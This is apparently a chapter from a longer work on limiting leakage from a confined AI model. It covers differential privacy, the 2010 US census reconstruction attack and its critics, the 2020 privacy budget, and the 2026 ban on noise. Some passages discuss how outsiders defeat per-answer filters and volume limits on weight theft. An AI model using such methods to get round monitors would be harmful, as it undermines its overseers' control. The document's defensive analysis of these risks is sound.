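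Finzi and colleagues introduce *epiplexity*, the amount of reusable structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Training a model on the data and recording how far and how slowly its prediction errors fall gives a rough estimate. Epiplexity could be a better measure than bits for a large collection of answers. However, it depends on the order of the data, so an observer can learn more from the same answers in one sequence than in another. It also doesn't measure what the structure is useful for, so a thousand answers about poetry could score the same as a thousand about poisons.

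### What carries over from private records

Differential privacy can offer a budget because private records have four properties. The three kinds of material that a confined model can leak have these properties to very different degrees.

| Property | Stored data | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret is defined in advance | Yes, a record or document | Yes, a particular file | Only where someone has listed it |
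| One item has little influence on an answer | In statistics, not in quotations | Not applicable, since the whole file is the secret | One document may matter little, but the subject as a whole matters a great deal |
| Noise leaves the answers useful | For totals and averages | Not needed for a limit on volume | Rarely |
| The guarantee holds whatever the outsider knows | Yes | For the number of bytes, not for their value | No |

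Fano's bound uses K, the number of possible values of a defined secret. Know-how has no definite K, even in the version of the bound for approximate guesses, because a procedure can be worded in many ways and often works with different steps. A test question with a fixed list of answers has a definite K, but the bound then covers only that question.

Limiting the influence of each single record is not enough to hide a whole subject. If a model can learn the subject from 1,000 documents, the training would have to hide all of them together. Under the basic rule, keeping the total privacy loss to 1 would allow each document only 0.001. Training that private would also hide almost anything else found in fewer than 1,000 documents, including many harmless specialities. Stored files pose a different problem, because when a model answers a question about a contract by quoting it, that one document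 determines the entire answer, and no small ε can describe the exchange.

Noise that hides one person's data barely affects a large count, but it can ruin a set of instructions. If a model randomly gets one step in ten wrong, an honest user's work fails and may become dangerous. But a determined outsider can ask about the same step in different ways and compare the replies to look for errors.

Differential privacy makes no assumption about prior knowledge, which may be its hardest property to replace. Information censorship's guarantee holds only for the outsiders the operator specifies. A reply that establishes the truth scores about 20 bits for someone who had thought that truth had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and about 30 bits for someone who had thought the chance was one in a billion. If the operator included every possible outsider, the worst-case score would have no limit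 and the mechanism could never return a real answer. If the operator leaves some out, the guarantee depends on a guess about what people know. An expert who lacks one step is a particular problem, because the reply that supplies it looks like a small part of a long procedure.

Limiting the volume of outgoing data provides most of the protection against theft of a model's weights. The weights are a fixed file, and if that file were a random terabyte, an outsider who received a hundredth of the bytes could not reconstruct the rest. Real weights are not random, so someone who owns a similar model may need fewer bytes, but an operator can still state a limit and enforce it without judging what any answer means.

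## Experiments on published tables: reconstructing the 2010 US census

The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people in the United States, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. US law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2025) describes a later attempt by Bureau staff and contractors to recover individual records from the published statistics alone. Abowd and colleagues call it the first demonstration by a national statistical agency that the kind of reconstruction in Dinur and Nissim's theorem works at scale.

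### Two sets of rules for one file

The Bureau published the 2010 data in two forms. *Microdata* are records of individual people with the names removed. *Tables* are counts, such as the number of white men aged 26 in California. The Bureau considered microdata dangerous, so it released only a 10 per cent sample, blurred some values and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed, as most statistical agencies did, that combining people into counts protected their privacy, so its tables could describe a single *block*, the smallest census area. The country had 6.2 million inhabited blocks, some with only one resident.

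Both forms came from a file in which the Bureau had already *swapped* the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Bureau targeted people who were unique in their block and made swaps more likely in small blocks. The swaps did not change any block's total population or number of adults. After swapping, 96.4 per cent of records still matched the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 74 per cent in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

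Each table also left out some detail. Most block tables grouped ages into ranges. Tables for tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people, gave single years of age but used broader racial categories. Anyone reviewing a single table would have found only incomplete counts taken from a swapped file. But *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) quotes the committee that approved the release as saying that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real", and that planning for 2020 should deal with it.

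### One possible set of ages

A small invented block shows how tables that pass separately can fail together. Suppose an office publishes these figures about four residents, with ages in whole years:

| Group | People | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 35 | not given |
| Women and girls | 3 | 26 | 34 |
| Adults | 3 | 44 | not given |

About 20,000 sets of four ages have a mean of 35, and 547 sets of three adult ages have a mean of 44. The row for women and girls leaves 11 possible sets. All three rows together leave one:

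1. The four ages add up to 140 and the three female ages to 78, so the only male resident is 62.
2. The adults' ages add up to 132, so the only child is 8. The male resident is 62, so the child is a girl.
3. The median female age is 34, so one woman is 34. The other is 78 − 8 − 34 = 36.

The 2010 experiment used counts instead of averages, but the reasoning is the same. Abowd and colleagues give the example of a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows only one man aged 67 to 69, another shows one white man in that age range, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. A neighbour who knows that the man is 68 can learn that the file records him as white and non-Hispanic, even though 12 of the 16 residents are Black. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for that block.

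### Thirty-four tables and 97 million exact records

Abowd and colleagues used 34 tables, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts. The block tables distinguish two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 combinations of races, and Hispanic from non-Hispanic, which makes 9,576 possible types of resident. Let x_t be the number of residents of type t. Every published count is then an equation of the form

sum of x_t over all types t that fit the description = published count.

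If a table shows one white man aged 67 to 69, for instance, the x_t for all types matching that description add up to 1. Each x_t must be a non-negative whole number. Commercial software searched for values that satisfied all the equations.

The 38 age groups come from combining two block tables. One divided residents into 23 age ranges, and the other gave single years of age for people under 20. Together they give the exact number of males and females at each age up to 21 and in each of 16 ranges above that. Any errors in the reconstruction therefore had to be in race, ethnicity or the exact age within a range.

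More than one file may fit the tables, so finding one does not prove that it is the right one. Abowd and colleagues therefore also calculated how large a share of a block's records could differ between any two files that fit. If that share is zero, only one file is possible, and every record in the block is compromised under the definition that Dobkin and colleagues used in 1979. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that such problems can be extremely hard to solve in the worst case, but the software produced a bound on the share for every inhabited block in the country.

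The published tables allowed only one solution for 70 per cent of inhabited blocks. These were mostly small blocks, with 97 million residents in total, or 31 per cent of the population. Across the whole country, at most 20.1 per cent of the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's swapped file, if ages count as matching when they fall in the same group. Comparison with the confidential file showed that at least 95 per cent were right. An outsider could not make that comparison, but could work out from public data alone which blocks had only one solution.

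An earlier run had used 32 of the 34 tables. It found a single solution for 65 per cent of blocks, which had 83 million residents. The other two tables gave counts by race, one for all residents and one for adults. Adding them uniquely determined the records of another 14.3 million people. Neither table would have looked unusual to a reviewer, and their effect depended entirely on the other tables the Bureau published. The 34 tables contained about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics, so a reconstruction from all the statistics could only have determined more records.

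The Bureau's grouping of ages in block tables hid many people's exact ages, but did not prevent an outsider from distinguishing them from their neighbours. The reconstructed records matched 91.9 per cent of the original, unswapped answers by age group, but only 46.6 per cent by exact age. Forty-four per cent of the population had a unique combination of block, sex and age.

Some users of census data had already been rebuilding records from tables. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) quotes a state demographer who said that this was possible in past censuses, but "a pain in the neck".

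### From records to names

Reconstructed records have no names. To *re-identify* someone, an outsider must match a record to a person on a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages. The outsider can then add the record's race and ethnicity to that person's entry. Abowd and colleagues tested this with two lists and checked the results against the original census answers.

One list, from about 2010, came from four commercial data companies and had 286.7 million usable entries. The outsider could link 166.1 million of them to a reconstructed record. In 68.5 million cases, or 41.2 per cent of the links, the record belonged to the right person and the inferred race and ethnicity were correct. Much of the failure was due to the list itself, since only 37 per cent of its entries matched the census on the person, their block, sex and age group.

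The other list represented an outsider with excellent information. It contained people's identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, but not their race or ethnicity. Of its 276 million entries, 267.8 million linked to a record, and 208.5 million of those links (77.9 per cent) were correct.

These figures are newer than the ones most critics discuss. During a lawsuit over the 2020 census, the Bureau had released results from an earlier version of the experiment, in which it used the commercial data to correctly re-identify 17 per cent of the population.

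### What guessing would achieve

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with the national mix of ages and sexes, then chose random combinations of age and sex, such as a woman of 43. Somebody in the block matched 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8 per cent of the time, so about 41 per cent of random guesses should match a resident on all four characteristics, compared with 46.5 per cent for the Bureau's reconstruction.

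Jarmin and colleagues replied that the simulation counted matches wrongly. The Bureau allowed each real person to match only one reconstructed record, while the simulation let any number of guesses match the same person. Someone who guessed "woman of 50" every time would score 57 per cent under the simulation's rules, although women of 50 made up less than 1 per cent of the population. The simulation measures how often a block contains at least one person who fits the guess, which is a poor guide to how many residents an outsider has described correctly.

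The reply seems right, and Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures for small blocks also weaken their case. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses matched age and sex 2.6 per cent of the time, while the reconstruction matched age, sex, race and ethnicity just over 20 per cent of the time. They suggested the 20 per cent was luck, because guessing an exact age within a five-year range succeeds one time in five. That works only if the reconstruction already had the sex, race, ethnicity and age range right. They say that one set of published tables can be rearranged into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy", apart from exact ages. They disagreed with the Bureau mainly about whether this was a threat.

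However, they were right that the results need a baseline. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) proposed simply guessing the most common combination of race and ethnicity in the block. Abowd and colleagues later tested this method and another that guesses each combination in proportion to how often it occurs in the block. The table shows how often each method was right among the people it could link. The last two columns cover only people in blocks with a single solution who were unique in their block by sex and age group and did not have its most common race and ethnicity.

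| Source of the inference | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Unlike neighbours, commercial list | Unlike neighbours, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Commonest in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| In proportion to the block | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| The confidential swapped file | 48.5% | 85.3% | 96.4% | 95.6% |

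The critics were right about the population as a whole, because guessing the most common combination did better than reconstruction with the commercial list and almost as well with the accurate list. But that guess nearly always failed for people unlike their neighbours, and for them the reconstruction was almost as accurate as the Bureau's confidential file.

According to the paper's abstract, an outsider could infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people with 95 per cent accuracy, but 3.4 million is the size of the whole group on the accurate list. The outsider could link 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.3 million. The rest could not be linked using the swapped file either, so swapping had protected about 28 per cent of the group. With the commercial list, the outsider inferred race and ethnicity correctly for 560,000 people.

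The less extreme cases cover more people. Almost 24 million people lived in blocks of fewer than 100 residents and did not have the most common race and ethnicity, and the reconstruction was right about them more than half the time.

### Which baseline to use

Abowd and colleagues' baseline is what an outsider could infer if the target's own record were missing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white alone in 2020. Someone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, and would be just as likely to be right if that resident had never answered the census, because the guess relies on a fact about the county. But if the 68-year-old man in Jefferson County had not answered, the neighbour would have found nobody in his age group in the tables.

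Differential privacy is based on this comparison, which seems the best one for judging whether publication harmed a particular respondent. The results for unusual people matter most because their answers cannot be guessed, so correct inferences about them must come largely from their own records. An average over everyone hides this because most people resemble their neighbours.

The Bureau could not run the comparison exactly, because it would have had to remove one person, repeat the swaps, tables and reconstruction, and then do the same for everyone else. It used the two guessing methods instead. These may overstate how accurate guessing would be without a person's data, because both use the published mix of races in the person's block, which may itself reveal that person's race if the block is very small.

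A test of capability leakage from a confined model should likewise report separate results for questions whose answers an outsider could not guess or look up. If there are only a few such questions, the average score will barely change when the model leaks their answers.

The people unlike their neighbours are also a good test of stronger protection. When Abowd and colleagues swapped half of all housing units, reconstruction with the accurate list was still right about 78 per cent of the time for this group. The noise the Bureau adopted for 2020 lowered this to about 22 per cent, close to the accuracy of guessing in proportion to the block's makeup.

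### When several files fit

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of files fit the published tables, so a result based on one of them proves nothing. He had reconstructed a single tract in Wyoming. Jarmin and colleagues answered that he had left out some of the published detail on race and the ages of young people, and had required ages to be exact. Many files may fit if exact ages count, but if they differ only over whether someone is 67 or 68, an outsider can still link the record and learn the person's race. The calculation of how much two solutions can differ settles the question for the blocks where they cannot differ at all. It does not show what an outsider can learn about the other 30 per cent of blocks, where most people live.

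Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, proposed a way to decide which records to trust when several files fit the published statistics. Their program starts from a random file and adjusts it until its statistics come close to the published ones. It does this 100 times from different random starts, then ranks each type of record by how often it appears in the results. If each run were a fair draw from all the files that fit, records that appeared more often would be more likely to be real. Dick and colleagues do not claim that the runs are fair draws, but they found that the ranking worked well in practice.

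They tested it on 50 tracts and 300 blocks from a synthetic version of the 2010 census, since the real records are confidential. Their baselines were guesses drawn from the mix of people in the country, the state, the county and so on down to the area itself. For the strongest baseline, they split the area's true records in half and used one half to guess the other. The program beat every baseline except this one, and it beat this one too when it started from the same guesses. In tract tests that left out the block, more than 90 per cent of its top-ranked candidates were correct, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct records in the tract.

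Keller and Abowd (2023), in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, endorsed the findings in defence of the Bureau's approach. Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment and counted how many people shared each record. The top-ranked record was always the most common one in the area, and in one block about 800 people shared it. Records that belonged to one person seldom ranked high, and almost none of the rare records the program produced were real. An outsider who followed the ranking would therefore be led to the people who were hardest to single out.

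Dick and colleagues responded that an outsider can learn private facts without singling anyone out. If two married men of 46 have identical records, anyone who obtains the record learns both men's incomes. This objection is fair for two men but much weaker for 800, because removing one of the 800 would hardly change what the tables reveal about him. The baseline used to answer Ruggles and Van Riper therefore supports Sánchez and colleagues here. For ordinary census tables, the search for blocks with only one solution is better evidence of danger than the ranking, since it can find people who are unlike anyone around them.

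The ranking may be more dangerous for richer data. Dick and colleagues also tested it on records with 16 to 21 facts about each person, taken from the American Community Survey, a much longer questionnaire. They gave the program only counts for combinations of two or three facts. More than 80 per cent of the candidates were real even at the bottom of the ranking when the program had counts for combinations of three. Far fewer people are likely to share a record that long, although Sánchez and colleagues' check covered only the census data.

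The program also can't estimate how likely a given record is to be real. It only ranks the records from most to least likely, so an outsider would need some other way to decide where in the list to stop.

### Did the tables break confidentiality?

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, argued that the Bureau confused inferring people's attributes with re-identifying them, which by their definition requires a unique link between a person and a record. Their example is a block of ten white, non-Hispanic men, all aged 44. An outsider with a list of names can give all ten the right race and ethnicity, but cannot tell which record belongs to whom. If the records also gave each man's position in his household, and all ten positions were different, a guess at any one man's record would have only a one-in-ten chance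 of being right.

Jarmin and colleagues use a broader definition. If a data set shows that all ten men of a certain age and background in one postcode have cancer, they consider the men's confidentiality broken, even though nobody can tell the records apart. This definition is hard to reconcile with the test of removing one person's record. Without one of the ten men, the data would still show that the other nine had cancer, and an outsider would probably guess correctly about the tenth. Whether the men's confidentiality was broken depends on which principle one prefers, and reconstruction experiments can't settle that choice.

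The dispute matters less for the 2.4 million people in the table's last column. Each was the only person in the block with that sex and age group, so the link was unique, and each had a race or ethnicity that one would not guess from the neighbours' answers. An outsider can recover only the swapped file, never the original, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer point out, but for this group about 95 per cent of the inferences agreed with what people had originally told the census.

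Ruggles has argued that an outsider who found most of the reconstructed data to be wrong would give up. His argument is weaker now that the Bureau has shown that an outsider can use public data to identify which blocks have exact solutions. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues reply that attackers have little incentive to report a breach, and that the Bureau generally does not confirm suspected ones. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the tables were safe, though the experiment gives no evidence that anyone has exploited them.

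Critics also doubt that the reconstructed information would be of much value to an attacker. Ruggles and Van Riper note that age, sex, race and home ownership are often available from public sources such as voter registers. Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity for illustration, and say that the same approach with household tables could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than a lease allows. They did not test this, so the experiment does not show how many households the 2010 tables exposed in that way.

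## Practice in a statistical agency: budgets, review and the 2026 ban on noise

The reconstruction of the 2010 tables convinced the Census Bureau that swapping no longer protected people well enough, so it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. The privacy researcher Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau compared several methods that would stop the reconstruction attack and chose the one that kept the statistics most useful. This choice required the Bureau to quantify how much a census's tables could together reveal about one person.

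### One budget for a whole file

The first detailed product was the redistricting file of August 2021, which states use to draw electoral districts. It counts people by race, ethnicity and whether they are old enough to vote, and homes by whether they are occupied or vacant, all down to single blocks. These counts shared one budget with a total ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 went to the tables about people and 2.47 to those about housing. The δ was 10⁻¹⁰.

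The system worked in three steps:

1. It counted the residents of each type at six geographic levels, from the whole country down to the block, and added separate random noise to every count.
2. Starting with the country and moving down, it looked for whole numbers, none below zero, that were close to the noisy counts and added up to the figures for the larger area.
3. It built the published tables from those numbers. This cost no further budget, because it used only the noisy output.

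The noise followed a bell curve. Losses from such noise are easiest to add in a unit called ρ, which is half the sum of squares that Whitehouse and colleagues' filter tracks. The tables about people shared a total ρ of 2.56. If a table puts each person in exactly one category and receives an amount ρ, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of 1/√ρ.

The table below shows how the Bureau divided the budget between levels. The last column shows how large the noise would have been if each level had used its entire share on one table. In practice, each level split its share among several tables, so the noise in each was larger.

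| Level | Share of the budget for people | Least possible noise per count (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 2.5% | 3.9 people |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.9 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 3.1 |

The Bureau gave blocks very little and advised users to combine them into larger areas, where independent errors partly cancel.

The Bureau published the exact population of each state, without noise, because it determines the state's seats in the House of Representatives. It also added no noise to the number of homes in each block, or to the number of prisons, dormitories and other shared residences of each type. The ε guarantee doesn't cover what these figures reveal, since an exact answer has no finite privacy loss.

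A committee of senior managers, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, set the total privacy-loss budget and decided how to divide it. In April 2021 the Bureau released trial tables, made from 2010 data, with an ε of 12.2. Data users objected that the tables were too inaccurate, and in June the committee raised ε to 19.61. It set separate budgets for later files, including those on age and household type, and the losses from those files add to the 19.61. Across the whole census, the accounting therefore worked more like the odometer of Rogers and colleagues, which tracks a running total, than like a filter, which enforces a ceiling.

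An ε of 17.14 is very large by the standards of the theory. It allows one person's answers to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 28 million. Under Swanberg and colleagues' bound, an outsider with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret could in the worst case raise that chance to 97 per cent. The protection looked far better in the Bureau's tests, where reconstruction did little better than guessing for people unlike their neighbours. Desfontaines accepts that the Bureau chose its settings for usefulness at a tolerable level of protection rather than for the strength of the proof. Most of the evidence that the 2020 tables are safe is therefore experimental, and a better attack could weaken it.

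### What the noise did to the figures

The committee's main accuracy target was for the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in an area to be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95 per cent of the time. The target applied to areas of at least 500 people, and the final settings met it in tests on 2010 data.

*Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) compared the new system with swapping. It found that the raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial residents. Adjusting the counts to fit together removed most of the error, and the resulting tables were about as accurate as those produced by swapping. The remaining errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, but they could be substantial in places with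 few residents.

Some of them were also absurd. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the census had recorded 14 people in a Chicago block that consisted entirely of a bend in the river. Published counts can't be negative, so noise can only add people to an empty block. Those people have to come from fuller blocks nearby, because the totals must agree. The number of homes in the block was exact, but the system protected people and homes separately, so it could assign residents to a block with no homes.

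Swapping had put false figures into block tables for three censuses, and users had mostly treated them as true because they couldn't tell which households the Bureau had swapped. Desfontaines thinks the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010, but he gives equal weight to the fact that nobody could ignore the errors any longer. Demographers had to change how they worked. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the new method, but lost.

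### Reviewed outputs and vetted researchers

The Bureau also reviews what leaves the confidential files and limits who may work inside them. These controls don't depend on noise, but they don't remove the risk entirely either. As Jarmin and colleagues point out, US statistical agencies have acknowledged since 1978 that any public release from confidential data carries some risk.

The legal basis is Title 13 of the US Code. McKenna (2019), in *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau’s Disclosure Review Board*, quotes its two main prohibitions. The Bureau may not publish anything that identifies a particular person or business, and only its sworn officers and employees may examine individual reports. An outside researcher who needs the records must therefore get a project approved, pass a background check and take the same lifelong oath as the staff. Wrongful disclosure carries up to five years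 in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

These researchers work in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure sites that are often at universities. They can use the detailed records there but can take out only results that have passed review. The Census Bureau's handbook for such researchers, *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), sets out the rules for taking results out, based on guidance from the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board.

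Suppose a researcher asks to release the average income of 412 nurses in a county, and a month later asks to release the average for the 411 who were born in the United States. A reviewer who has both requests can see that the groups differ by one person, and can refuse the second. This reviewer is a history-aware monitor who knows the researcher's name and the project's purpose, and can take days to decide. Automated monitors rarely have these advantages.

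Requiring researchers to give their names and accept legal duties also helps deter collusion, because two sworn researchers who pooled their results to identify someone would risk prison. Some AI companies use a similar approach when they give vetted customers a less restricted model.

The weakness is in the review of results before they leave the centre. A reviewer can compare a request with the project's earlier ones, but can hardly check it against everything the Bureau has ever published. Once a result is public, anybody can combine it with others, including people who never swore an oath. The centres are also a poor substitute for public tables. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that users are concerned about the cost of access and delays, especially for smaller institutions.

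### The order of 4 June 2026

The Bureau had intended to keep using differential privacy in 2030. Its parent department ended that plan. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known by its number, DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June and applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It ranks three categories of protection:

- Coarsening, meaning less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges, is the preferred category for every product.
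- Suppression, meaning the withholding of particular values, is a last resort. The agencies may use it only where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- Noise infusion is forbidden for every product.

The order makes accurate and objective information the Department's "primary objective". It also provides that the policy should not be interpreted as conflicting with any law, so the duty of confidentiality in Title 13 remains.

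The text defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values. Swapping adds no values, but the Bureau's leaders have decided that the ban covers it. They explained their reading at a meeting of statisticians in Boston on 2 August, which *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes in detail. The ban also covers synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) when it is the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data for purposes such as testing code.

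The ban still allows one random method, probabilistic rounding to a multiple of five, which changes a count of 416 to 415 four times in five and to 420 one time in five. The Bureau classes this as coarsening. According to Hart, staff need approval for each product that uses it and may not use it for the 2030 census. It cannot replace differential privacy, because it gives no finite ε. A true count of 415 always stays at 415, so anyone who sees 420 knows that the true count was higher than 415.

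The order doesn't cover everything released from the confidential files. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, an article for data users, explains that the Bureau's own products don't include reports by outside researchers at a data centre or staff working papers that carry a disclaimer. Both may still use noise. The exemption makes sense administratively, but an outsider can combine a working paper with an official table as easily as they can combine two official tables.

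### Accuracy as the first priority

According to the Bureau's article, the main reason for the change was that people had come to believe noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. At the Boston meeting, officials added that noise alters figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. They also argued that people can see and allow for the effects of coarsening and suppression. George Cook, the acting director, said the order meant that the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected".

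The argument about visibility works well against swapping. A reader can see that a cell is blank or that an age is given as a range, but nobody outside the Bureau could see which households it had swapped. The argument is much weaker against the 2020 method, because the Bureau published the size of the noise, so users could work out how far off a figure was likely to be.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the ban either. The order allows agencies to round a county's population to the nearest hundred, which can introduce an error of 50 people, but forbids them from adding noise with a standard deviation of 2. If accuracy were the only concern, the order would have limited the size of the error and let the agencies choose the method.

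Several statisticians at the meeting made roughly this complaint. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired it, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Jarosz and colleagues report that at least three speakers accepted that prioritising accuracy was a matter of policy, but said that the agency's experts should choose the technique. Hart, who leads a non-profit group called the Data Foundation, told the meeting that the Bureau had also confused policy with technique, by presenting its choice of ε as technical when it was a judgement about acceptable risk. He seems right, because a committee can't determine which value of ε a country ought to choose just by calculating what each one does to the tables.

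The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group of the Bureau's experts had compared ten approaches for 2030, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. The group had agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee would best protect total population counts. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the officials in Boston supported the new policy with anecdotes but offered no solid research.

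Critics mainly fear the loss of detail about small places and small groups. In *An American privacy emergency*, a protest that many other computer scientists signed, Dwork (2026) accepts that coarsening and suppression worked well enough for most national figures. Those methods failed for fine local and industrial detail, so agencies adopted noise. The Bureau had used swapping in the census since 1990, noise in its quarterly workforce figures since 2002 and differential privacy in its commuting maps since 2008. The last redistricting file made without any of these methods dates from 1980. It had less detail on race than later files, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas.

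Some evidence from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) points the other way. The BEA had been about to adopt noise, switched to aggregation and rounding because of the order, and says it can now publish more data. It appears to be comparing this with its previous method, so noise might have allowed it to publish even more. Still, the case shows that agencies sometimes withhold more data than they need to, and that careful grouping can recover some of it.

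Some objections to the order concern motive and procedure. Dwork argues that it skipped legally required steps and serves political aims, and quotes a think tank's complaint that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship from the census. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked plans that use the order as a reason to drop race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 questionnaire. These charges are serious if true, but they have little bearing on whether coarsened tables can keep people's answers secret, which Dwork's post addresses with a separate example.

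### Four firms and five totals

The example builds on one about a small county's business statistics, by Nathan Goldschlag in EIG's *a new threat to economic data*. If the county has one brewery, an exact count of brewery workers reveals that firm's size. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn how many people the other employs.

In Dwork's version, the county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, and each has one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes no figure for a single firm. It merges brewing and bottling to give a total for each town, and merges the towns to give a total for each industry. With invented numbers, the confidential file might look like this:

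| | Brewery | Bottling company | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| South Bend | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Industry total | 65 | 30 | 95 |

The agency withholds the four figures for individual firms and publishes only the totals. This is safe so far, because the totals don't determine any firm's size. Adding 5 workers each to the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, and taking 5 from each of the other two firms, would leave every total unchanged.

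The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company also happen to be publicly owned. Suppose the agency adds a total for publicly owned firms, which is 58. It covers two firms, like the others, and would pass the same test. But now

North Bend brewery = (North Bend total + brewing total + public total − county total) / 2 = (52 + 65 + 58 − 95) / 2 = 40.

The first three totals all include the North Bend brewery, and each of the other three firms appears in just one of them. Adding these totals and subtracting the county total leaves the brewery counted twice, so half of the result is its workforce. Subtracting the brewery's workforce from each of the three totals gives the workforces of the other firms.

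A real agency would probably refuse to publish a total for only two firms, because each owner could subtract their own figure to find the other's. But totals for larger groups can also reveal individual figures. In Dobkin and colleagues' example, nine political donors appeared only in groups of three, and twelve totals revealed every gift.

Rounding helps more, but its protection is limited. If the agency rounds each total to the nearest five, it publishes 50 and 45 for the towns, 65 and 30 for the industries and 60 for the publicly owned firms. Every set of whole numbers that fits these figures puts the brewery's workforce between 37 and 43. That range is probably precise enough for a competitor, and more rounded totals could narrow it further. Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to rounding errors as well as to random ones.

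Coarsening each release is therefore a per-exchange filter unless someone also checks the releases together. The order doesn't forbid a joint check, but the only evaluation it requires is a review of the laws that apply to "each particular statistical product". Cook told the Boston meeting that Title 13 still prohibits publishing data that would permit reconstruction, but no one can verify compliance by looking at one product at a time.

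The Bureau can examine many releases together. If staff checked proposed tables the way the 2010 study checked published ones, they would be doing query auditing on a national scale. The check would have to cover older tables, the exempt research papers and outside knowledge, such as which firms are publicly owned.

The same reasoning applies to an overseer who has a confined model answer sensitive questions in general terms, which is a form of coarsening. A patient outsider may be able to combine vague answers on overlapping subjects into a specific one, and making each answer a little vaguer only raises the number of answers needed.

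A budget limits total disclosure directly, whatever the outsider knows or combines. But somebody has to announce a figure and then defend the errors it causes, as the committee found in 2021. Coarsening also trades detail for protection, but an agency can do it table by table without ever stating how much it has disclosed overall. This probably makes coarsening more politically acceptable, but it also makes it harder for anyone, including the agency, to notice when the total has become too large.

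### Releases since the order

The American Community Survey was affected first. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said that it couldn't yet set a release date for the survey's 2025 one-year figures because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested to the Secretary of Commerce about an "indefinite delay".

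The delay was about seven weeks. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports that the figures appeared on 29 October, whereas the Census Bureau (2025) had scheduled the previous year's for 11 September. Their publication makes Desfontaines's prediction that new releases would be either useless or very unsafe look too strong, at least on usefulness. But one-year figures are the easier case, because the Census Bureau (2026) publishes them only for areas with at least 65,000 people, plus a supplementary set for areas with at least 20,000.

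Five-year figures, which pool answers to describe much smaller places, will be a harder test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the 2021–2025 set in January 2027. The previous set was due on 29 January 2026, so that would not be clearly late. The new set will still contain noise, because four of its five years come from files that the Bureau had already protected in the old way, and the order lets staff reuse such files if they add no more noise. The first set with no noise in any year will be the one for 2025–2029.

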